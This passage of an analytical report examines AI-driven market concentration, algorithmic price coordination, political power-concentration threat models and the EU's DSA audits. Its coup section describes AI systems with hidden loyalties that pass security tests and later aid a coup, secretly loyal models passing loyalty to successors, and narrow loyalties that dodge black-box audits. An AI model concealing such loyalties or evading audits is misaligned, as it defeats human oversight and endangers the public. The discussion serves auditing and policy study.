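Jackson and Hogg warn that they did not test whether each layer is a market in the economic sense. The GPU figure leaves out the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which customers can't buy but can rent through the two companies' clouds. A broader market definition that included these chips would reduce Nvidia's share. In China, where US restrictions have limited its sales, Nvidia had an estimated 54% share in 2025 and Huawei 28%, in a count that includes other kinds of AI chip.

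The cloud figure covers all cloud computing, most of which may have little to do with AI. It also depends on the source. If three firms together hold 60% of the market, the index could be as low as 1,200, which is moderate concentration. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, cites a 2023 estimate of 74%, which would put the index at 1,825 or more, just inside the "highly concentrated" range.

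High concentration in a lower layer can affect products that seem to compete vigorously. Ten hiring tools with 10% of the market each have an index of 1,000, but all ten may run on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Jackson and Hogg cite a CMA investigation of cloud computing which found that the supply of AI chips had fallen behind demand for three years. Late deliveries from Nvidia in 2024 were a key reason one cloud provider expected less revenue from AI in 2025. An auditor of a single hiring tool could list its cloud provider and chips, but would have to look beyond the tool to learn whether the vendor could get enough chips elsewhere.

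### Do the models compete?

Reliable market shares are harder to find for models and for the applications built on them. The OECD brief gives none for either layer and says the data are difficult to obtain. Analysts have used substitutes such as visits to chatbots' websites, but these counts leave out businesses that use a model through their own software, and they give a visit by a paying company the same weight as one by a casual user.

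Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, predicted that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Their main reason was that training a model is expensive while running it for another customer is cheap. If training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $10 a year to serve, one firm with 100 million customers spends $20 per customer in its first year. Two firms that each train a model and split those customers evenly spend $30 per customer. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among weaker models, many of which are free to download.

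Competition among leading developers has since been stronger than a natural monopoly would suggest. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers selling a model that no competitor matches at a lower price rose from two to eight over three years, and that a developer typically keeps this position for only a few months. The price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD attributes this partly to openly available models, which make it cheaper to enter the market and put pressure on established firms' prices.

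Prices can fall sharply even while firms gain market power. Suppose a developer's cost of handling a task falls from $5 to $0.50, and it cuts the price from $10 to $2. The price has fallen 80%, but the developer now charges four times its cost, up from twice. To tell whether customers are getting the benefit of cheaper technology, an analyst needs cost data, which developers rarely publish. A lower price per unit of text also does not guarantee a lower bill. The OECD notes that AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do. If an agent uses ten times as much text at a fifth of the price, the task costs twice as much.

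The rapid turnover among the leading developers is better evidence of competition, because a firm with a secure monopoly would not keep losing its lead. But it doesn't show who makes the sales, since customers might stay with a familiar supplier long after a rival has a better model.

The OECD expects the risks to grow, mainly because the same companies own clouds, models and popular applications and can favour their own products. The five largest US technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026, which few newcomers could match. The evidence for market power is clearest in chips, where Nvidia has a very large market share and gross margins above 70%. But Jackson and Hogg point out that even there, high profits may initially be a reward for innovation. They see more danger later, if a dominant firm turns its effort to keeping rivals out.

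### How quick reactions can keep prices high

Firms with modest shares can also have market power if they stop undercutting one another. Pricing software could make this easier, because it can track rivals' prices constantly and respond at once.

In a hypothetical market, two petrol stations each earn €10 an hour at a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns €18 an hour until its rival responds. The rival then cuts its own price for 24 hours, during which both earn €5 an hour. Afterwards, both return to the high price.

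| Time before the rival responds | Extra profit from the cut | Profit lost in the next 24 hours | Result of cutting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | €192 | €120 | Gain of €72 |
| 1 hour | €8 | €120 | Loss of €112 |

The fast rival makes the price cut unprofitable, so the high price lasts even if the owners never talk to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes research, including simulations by Calvano and co-authors (2020), in which pricing programs learned to coordinate in this way. The programs used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that some investors in the European Central Bank's simulated fund also used. They learned to charge high prices and to temporarily punish a competitor's price cut. But the results depend on how the programs are designed and which ones compete with each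 other. Some combinations strengthen competition, so economists needed data from a real market.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and a colleague, 2024) examined pricing data from Germany's petrol stations, whose prices are public. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

No public record listed which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it adjusted its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. For each aspect, they identified the week with the clearest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes were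 in the summer of 2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because stations that expected higher profits may have been more likely to buy the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. They chose this measure because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, regardless of any one station's prospects. They estimated that the software raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. That estimate would be too high if the brands that promoted the software did something else at the same time that raised margins.

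The effect depended on the competitors nearby:

| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, of which only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, which all adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too.

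The stations' behaviour supports this reading. In markets where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match a cut at once has little to gain from making one, so these quick responses can discourage price cuts, even though they might look like fierce competition to a driver.

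Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study. They couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program or different ones, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software to find out.

An auditor could easily miss the effect. Suppose one of two neighbouring stations installs the software and hires an auditor, who correctly reports that it has not raised margins. A year later the other station installs it too, and margins at both stations rise, although the first station's software has not changed. The audit's result held only for the market as it was when the auditor measured it.

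### When rivals share a vendor

Competing firms that buy the same software may also share information through it. The vendor can collect private data from each customer and use it to recommend prices to all of them. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub.

Clark and Ershov give the example of RealPage, whose software helps apartment building owners set rents. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 US lawsuits accusing owners of using the software to coordinate on higher rents. Plaintiffs in a January 2023 lawsuit made a similar accusation against Las Vegas hotel operators who used a program called Rainmaker.

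In these cases, unlike in the simulations of pricing programs, the plaintiffs allege that firms coordinated through a common vendor. Competition law already covers firms that explicitly agree to fix prices, even if they use software to do it. Clark and Ershov explain that most countries' laws don't forbid pricing programs from learning to avoid undercutting one another if each firm buys its software independently. Courts usually look for communication between competitors, partly because they can't observe the pricing rules a manager has in mind.

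Investigators can examine pricing software, so some economists have suggested that the law should ban certain pricing rules, such as punishing a rival for a price cut. An auditor could then check a single program against the ban. Clark and Ershov describe the rules as written in the code, but a program that has learned its strategy from experience may not contain its rule as a line of code. The auditor would have to infer the rule from how the program behaves.

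### Finding the causes of market power in one product

Clark and Ershov propose testing pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. An auditor could let a program settle on a price against an artificial competitor, have the competitor cut its price for a day, and then restore the competitor's old price. If the program keeps its price low for a while after the competitor's has gone back up, and then returns to its earlier price, it may be punishing the cut. A program that only matches the competitor's current price would be harder to judge, because price matching is common in competitive markets too.

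The auditor could also test the program against a copy of itself. This would probably have given a better warning about the German stations than a study of one adopter's margins, but it would cover only the case in which both firms use that program. Five programs on the market make 15 possible pairings, including each program with its own copy, and some of those pairings may lead to lower prices. A vendor's auditor is unlikely to have access to the other four programs, but an authority could demand all five. The authority would also need the census that Clark and Ershov recommend, to know which pairings occur in practice.

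Pooling of rivals' data is easier to find because it happens inside one product, so an auditor doesn't need to study any others. An auditor of rent-setting software could change one landlord's unpublished rents in a test version, keep everything else the same, and check whether the recommendation to a competing landlord changes. If it does, private information is affecting a competitor's recommended rent. The auditor needs access to the vendor's system and realistic test data.

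Auditors can also test for self-preferencing, in which a company's system favours the company's own goods. Amazon, for instance, has built a chatbot into its shopping app. An auditor could show such a chatbot 100 pairs of equally good products and randomly choose which one in each pair carries the company's brand. An unbiased chatbot would recommend the company's brand about 50 times and rarely more than 60, so 75 recommendations would be good evidence of bias.

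The auditor could look for barriers to switching by trying to move a test customer to a competing service and recording the cost, the time and whatever stops working. Jackson and Hogg describe several obstacles that such a trial might reveal, including fees for taking data out of a cloud and connections that work with only one supplier. Many developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which works only with those chips, so a customer who changes supplier may have to rewrite programs as well as buy hardware. A technical trial would not reveal long contracts or exclusivity clauses, so the auditor would also need to read the agreements, as the FTC's staff did.

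The harm any of these features does depends on the market. An assistant that favours its vendor's own products could drive competitors out of business if the vendor has 40% of sales and customers find it expensive to move, but if the vendor has only 4%, annoyed customers can leave. Competition law often makes a similar distinction. Jackson and Hogg note that a refusal to license technology typically breaks the law only if the firm is dominant and others need the technology to compete in another market. An auditor who found a serious switching barrier could report it to a competition authority, which could then collect sales figures and ask customers whether they had alternatives.

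## Threat models of political power concentration

People who study political power concentration mostly write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a government, so they have much less to measure than economists, who can study market power with sales, prices and contracts from real firms. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments in the area and calls the existing work on people who use AI to seek power "largely theoretical".

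A good threat model can show that a route to harm is coherent, what conditions it needs and where somebody could block it, but not how likely the harm is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. If a takeover needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only 17%, even though each step is likely. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%. Small disagreements about the steps or the number of routes therefore become large disagreements about the risk.

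Expert opinion doesn't fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on risks including power centralisation. One participant cited the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of big US firms, as "fairly conclusive". But that share reflects where investors expect profits, and a highly valued company may still be unable to overrule a government.

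### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that seizing a state has required many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems that always comply replace 900 of these people, the chance rises to 37%. If they replace 990, it rises to 90%. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and one arrest can frighten them, but replacing them with compliant AI systems would still make the plot less likely to be exposed.

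Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

A head of state could openly require military or administrative AI to obey their orders even when those orders break the law. An auditor could detect such obedience in a single system by giving it clearly illegal orders in a simulation and recording whether it complied. The auditor would have to judge the system's responses against the constitution or criminal law, because an obedient system would pass a test of whether it does what its operator wants.

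The auditor would also need security clearance and access to the version in use, including its instructions. The leader who benefits might control both, and might also be the auditor's client. Even an honest auditor's report on one system would not show how many people the leader still needs to carry out an illegal order. In the example of the plot, the auditor would learn that the AI systems comply, but not whether the leader still needs 100 people or only 10.

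### What a test of one model can register

Martorell and colleagues measured how often 24 language models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, refuse to help people gain or remove power. The models refused 3% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 15% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 24% of requests to gain power by taking it from others. When the request was to take power from others, refusals rose from 14% if the target was one person to 41% if it was a whole society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so an audit of one model could detect that it differs from others in its willingness to help.

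The score is only partly about power, because the models also refused 20% of control requests that shifted nobody's power, and those that refused more of one kind of request tended to refuse more of the others. The requests had explicit aims, but a careful plotter could divide the work into tasks that look harmless. A government or developer could also retrain its own copy of a model so that it stops refusing.

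Some results appeared only because the researchers compared many models. When they swapped the nationalities of the user and the target, models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help US users take power from others. The gap in refusal rates between the US and Chinese sides was at most 1.7 percentage points. An auditor of one model might dismiss such a small difference as noise or attribute it to that model's developer. Martorell and colleagues argue that small biases could matter because so many people use these models, but they measured refusals, not whether refusals change who gains power.

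### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it secretly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Of their three risk factors, hidden loyalty is best suited to a single-system audit because it is a property of the system, regardless of who else uses it.

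Finding the loyalty may still be hard. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs seldom detected loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances, while inspecting the training data worked better. If a loyalty affects one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who samples 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. A law or a contract could address this by giving auditors access to the training data.

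*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how a secretly loyal model that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. An auditor inspecting the newest model's training data might therefore also have to inspect the older model that wrote or selected the data. But reusing a model across products also helps auditors. If 50 government products run on one model, a thorough audit of that model checks for weaknesses that all 50 could share.

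The auditor must also be able to report the finding to someone other than the beneficiary. According to *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, the forum post that introduced the overview, people who fear deliberate power-seeking disagree about whether the main danger is the head of an AI company or a head of state. A company's board would be a poor recipient if the chief executive controls it, as would a ministry if the president ordered the loyalty. Sending the same report to the company, a regulator and a legislative committee would make it harder for any one of them to suppress it.

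### Exclusive access

Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One sells access to anyone who can pay, while the other lets only five executives use its model and tells nobody. Tests of the models would produce the same results. The danger Davidson and his co-authors describe comes from the difference in access, because the five executives could plan strategy, persuade officials or break into computer systems with abilities that nobody else has.

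Large projects have required large staffs. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. An executive with enough AI workers could carry out a project without persuading that many people it was acceptable. How much the executive could do would depend on computing power as well as access, because someone who can run ten million copies of a model can do far more than someone who can run ten.

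An organisation-level auditor could find much of this in access logs, computing budgets and lists of who can switch off a model's safeguards. Outsiders currently know very little about it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study internal deployment, in which a developer makes a system available only inside its own organisation. They acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies do this, and warn that internal deployment could let power build up undetected. They want companies to set rules for who may use their most advanced internal systems, create two bodies to oversee that use, and give government agencies a description of each system before internal use begins.

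Some authorities may already have a mandate to ask about AI models used internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. A court might read the texts more narrowly, and a mandate to ask about internal models wouldn't oblige authorities to ask about power concentration.

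Even a complete set of one company's records can't show that its access is exclusive, because that depends on whether a rival has an equally good model. A three-month lead over the second-best model gives the five executives a brief advantage, but a three-year lead may give them time to make it permanent. Measuring the lead requires comparing unreleased models from several companies, which no company can do alone.

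### Losing influence without a plot

A coup needs somebody who wants power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how most people could lose their influence without anyone plotting it and without any AI system disobeying its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, companies that keep their staff will lose business to companies that don't. Workers will then have less to spend, so companies will have less reason to make what workers want. Governments will collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, and they will need fewer people to run offices,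 courts and armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and have less need to respond to their citizens.

They don't expect politics, markets and culture to correct one another reliably. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying. If the government taxes these companies and pays every citizen an income, people avoid poverty but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

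In a simplified example, a government collects €1,000 a year, including €600 from taxes on wages. Ten years later, AI has replaced half of the workforce, wage taxes bring in €300 and taxes on AI profits bring in €700. Total revenue is unchanged, but a general strike now threatens 30% of it instead of 60%. An auditor could examine every AI system in the country and correctly find that each one is accurate, lawful and obedient. These audits would still miss the fall from 60% to 30%, because they don't examine where the country's tax revenue comes from.

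Audits could detect smaller, local losses of control. Suppose officials overturned 8% of a benefits system's recommendations when it was new and now overturn 0.5%. Either the system has improved or the officials have stopped checking. An auditor could insert 100 wrong recommendations, with safeguards to keep them from affecting anyone, and count how many the officials catch. Officials who catch 90 still exercise judgement, but if they catch only 5, their review has become a formality. Repeated across many agencies, this test would be a useful measure of human control over administration. It would not show that strikes had lost their force, a loss the country would suffer even if its officials caught every error.

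*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places much of the intervention downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs, because it treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Disempowered workers can still vote as long as elections work, and they might slow the process down. The comparison with rentier states supports a tendency at most, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still take the decisions back or replace the system.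 Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition erodes these abilities, but they have no data yet on how fast.

### What to measure, and who could measure it

Several of these works propose metrics or safeguards that suggest what to track. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political metrics, from AI's share of national income to the complexity of new laws. They use legal complexity as a rough sign of whether people can understand the laws. The table turns these proposals into indicators and lists a body that could plausibly collect each one.

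| Indicator | Who could collect it |
|---|---|
| Who can use a company's unreleased models, and with how much computing power | An organisation-level auditor, or an agency with a legal right to the access logs |
| Each company's share of AI computing power | A competition authority, from chip sellers and data centre operators |
| The countries where data centres and chip factories stand | Trade and energy ministries |
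| Public services that would stop if one AI supplier withdrew | A national audit office, from contracts and trial shutdowns |
| Who can give orders to military AI systems | A legislative committee or inspector with security clearance |
| Wages' share of tax revenue, and AI's share of national income | Finance ministries and statistical offices |
| Company spending and major decisions that no person approves | Statistical offices, through surveys |
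| Complexity of new laws | Academics, from published texts |

Outsiders can estimate some of these, but the results depend heavily on what they count. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, which would make the sector about as concentrated as one with fewer than seven firms of equal size. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead counted known ties between companies, and its concentration index for computing and hardware corresponds to about 18 firms of equal size. Such a count can give a tie to a tiny supplier the same weight as a tie to Microsoft, so an authority that wants to know who controls computing power needs data on how much capacity each company controls.

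The audit office could also easily underestimate governments' dependence on one developer, because products from many vendors may run on that developer's model. To avoid this, the office would have to ask each vendor which model it uses.

Dependence on one AI supplier matters even if the supplier never threatens to withdraw. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical council that directs US AI development, whose members' AI advisers all run on one company's technology and subtly favour that company. Suppose the council has nine members, each with a 50% chance of supporting a proposal that benefits the company, and the advice raises each member's chance to 60%. If the members otherwise decide independently, the chance of a majority rises from 50% to 73%. An auditor could detect the bias in one adviser by asking it matched questions, as with a shopping chatbot that favours its owner's brand, but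 this test would not show that all nine members rely on the same company's technology.

None of these indicators has an agreed danger level. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its people, and they list tipping points as an open research question. Until researchers find such thresholds, changes in an indicator over time will probably be more informative than a single reading.

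Whoever collects this information may also have an interest in the result. A government that measures its own control over military AI could hide an inconvenient figure, and a government that gains access to companies' strongest models to prevent a corporate takeover might use them itself. 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Splitting the work among a regulator, an audit office, a legislature and outside researchers would reduce the danger, though these groups would need a way to share secret information.

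### How dangerous is concentration?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Stead and Hobbs, who worry much more about concentration, make a similar distinction in their definition. In their extreme case, AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become entrenched. A company with 80% of all computing capacity would be partway to acquiring power, but courts might still enforce the law against it, and a competitor might overtake it.

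Power may also stay distributed by default. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons: AI might not speed up its own development enough to give one company a lasting lead, existing institutions might redistribute the gains, and people who fear that AI won't reliably obey them might hesitate to use it in a coup. Leading developers typically keep a price advantage for only a few months, which is some evidence for this view. But this evidence comes from products on sale, while exclusive access involves models that companies keep to themselves.

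Some people see benefits in concentration. A developer without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety in order to win a race, and if only one party had the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe. This creates a policy conflict, because sharing capabilities is one of the main remedies for exclusive access. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing them widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties such as Congress and auditors. It also points out that the struggle to become the only powerful developer could make competitors more reckless.

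Audits for hidden loyalties largely avoid this conflict. They could expose tampering by a company's leaders, a foreign government or an AI system, and they don't require public access to the model. But the auditors need deep access, so each new audit team means more people who could steal or misuse the model.

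## What audits have found when told to look for systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, is the closest thing to a real test of auditing for systemic risk. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their own services and to pay for a yearly independent audit. Most of these companies run social networks, shops or search engines, but the law also covers the AI systems that rank their posts, choose their adverts and remove illegal content.

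### What the law asks for

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Three articles set out their duties on systemic risk:

- Under Article 34, a company must identify and assess its service's systemic risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
- Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
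- Under Article 37, it must hire an independent auditor each year, who gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative.

The DSA uses "systemic risk" differently from both finance and the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, describes these risks as arising from how the services are built and used. The DSA lists four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, children and people's well-being. All four concern society as a whole, but a company can assess them by looking only at its own service. Market power isn't on the list because a separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, deals with it.

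DSA auditors therefore have an easier job than someone looking for correlated failure. They have to judge how one service contributes to a harm, and they have a legal right to that service's data.

### The first audits

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert) reviews the first 19 DSA audit reports, which companies published at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. Most of their opinions on the systemic-risk duties were positive or positive with comments. They mostly checked procedures, looking at whether a company had documented its process, matched each risk to a measure and kept paperwork that broadly fitted the law.

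An auditor can check all of that without forming a view on the risks themselves. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not suggest that any particular feature should have had one.

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found the same approach in EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score each risk, but apparently did not judge the risks for itself. It also declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. Those systems determine what people see, so the auditors left out a likely source of several of the risks the law lists.

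The auditors inspected documents, interviewed managers and repeated procedures to see whether they worked at that moment. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to financial auditing. It suits a company's accounts, because a sound process for approving payments will probably still work next month unless somebody changes it. But a recommender system, which chooses what to show users, can behave differently for each one and change as they use it.

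Solarova and her co-authors recommend creating artificial users and recording what the platform shows them. They cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations without testing them would have misunderstood how the system works.

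The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued "disclaimers of opinion" on the main systemic-risk duties, meaning they gave no conclusion. They argued that the European Commission, which was already investigating these platforms, might have evidence they had not seen. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which all three accounting firms belong. Albert thinks the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that permits such gaps. He notes that EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, even though EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

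### The auditor that disagreed

The Commission was also investigating X, formerly Twitter, but X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its conclusions anyway. They included the only negative opinions on systemic-risk duties in the first round of audits.

According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect the risks. X told FTI it had a separate assessment of the data risks, but failed to produce it. X's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a protection, without considering that leaving the posts up might also add to the risk.

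A determined auditor can therefore find faults in a company's risk assessment, though X may also have complied less well than other platforms. But even FTI mostly found that X had examined its risks badly, and did not measure how large those risks were.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission was still investigating, and then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO, which belongs to the same industry coalition as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that X received no negative opinion on any individual duty that year. Someone who compared X's two audits without knowing that the auditor had changed might wrongly conclude that X had fixed its problems.

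### The second and third rounds

The second round, at the end of 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, counted the opinions on each duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design affects them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

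With so few audit reports, 5% is a single negative opinion and 9% is two. Auditors were much more willing to criticise companies on duties they could check by counting. For example, the law requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a report of illegal content, and 43% of the opinions on that duty were negative. An auditor can count the late replies in a sample of such reports, but no similar count can establish whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate.

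Across all duties, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. KPMG describes the drop as steady improvement, and part of it probably does reflect real improvement. But companies may also have learned what paperwork their auditors want, and X's results improved after it replaced its auditor.

Civil society groups that read the companies' own risk assessments were more critical. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* looked at what platforms reported about elections and public debate, and found that in the second round the platforms mostly consolidated their first reports instead of learning from them. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), which covers reports from 2023 to 2025, concludes that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

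By December 2026, companies had published part of the third round. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominated these reports and that companies now treat generative AI as a factor in all kinds of harm. Google, for instance, added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, the firm that X had replaced, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

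The most serious recent finding on systemic risk came from the regulator, the European Commission. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's investigation found millions of such adverts, which users had seen billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk reports.

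Meta can still respond to the accusation, and no one can know whether its auditor would have found the same problem. But in the first round of audits, the auditor gave no conclusion on Facebook's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the second round, Facebook and Instagram were again among the platforms with the highest share of duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

### Scope, incentives, benchmarks and access

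A better auditor could have corrected some of these failures, but not the narrow scope of the audits. Each DSA auditor examines one service, and nobody audits the platforms together. If a teenager spends 50 minutes a day on each of five apps, each platform's records show a fairly ordinary user, even though the total is more than four hours a day. Auditors can misjudge measures to reduce a risk for the same reason. If one platform removes 10,000 scam accounts and the scammers open 10,000 new ones elsewhere, the first platform's auditor will record a success even though the public is no safer.

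The DSA does provide for some comparison between platforms. National regulators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which publishes a yearly report with the Commission on the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that officials prepared for the first by searching the companies' risk assessments and audits. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted the second in July. The reports help identify risks that appear on many platforms. But a risk can be found on every platform without anyone having studied how the platforms affect one another, or how many people are exposed to it on several at once.

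Outside researchers may be better placed to do that. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that qualified researchers can now apply for data the largest platforms keep private, under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025. A research team with data from all five of the teenager's apps could estimate how many young people spend four hours a day on them, if it had a lawful way to match users between platforms.

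Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient, because the company chooses them, pays them and can hire someone else the next year. Of the 19 services in the first round, only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second. Others may have kept their auditors because those auditors had been generous.

The auditors also tended to fail in the same ways. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO all follow guidance from the same coalition, so adding a report from another of these firms would probably leave the same gaps. The DSA audits show that private auditing can become concentrated, although Brundage and colleagues support it partly because it keeps any one institution from controlling AI oversight.

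Brundage and his co-authors want to reduce the pressure on auditors by having them disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion. They also suggest a public-interest body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

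The DSA's auditors also lacked benchmarks. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not interpret the law, so EY mostly checked Facebook against the law's wording and Facebook's definitions of that wording. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as seven or more violations in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, though the audit did make the figure public, so others could criticise it. Holznagel argues that an auditor has to interpret the law to judge whether a company obeys it, even if different auditors then reach different conclusions.

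Regulators can supply some of the missing benchmarks. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies began comparing their practices with the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors after it published them in July 2025. Auditors can now cite the guidelines when they challenge a company's choices, though the guidelines aren't binding. Benchmarks for public debate would be harder to write, because people disagree about what healthy debate looks like and a government could abuse the power to define it.

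Lack of access to data seems to explain less. The DSA gives auditors a right to all relevant data, and EY reported no obstacles in its audit of Facebook. X failed to give FTI one document, but FTI could report that as a fault.

The public has had more trouble getting the companies' risk assessments. The European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for refusing to consider whether it could release a risk report by X. The Commission had relied on a general presumption that such reports should stay secret, and the Ombudsman disagreed. Without these assessments, outsiders can't tell whether an auditor overlooked something obvious.

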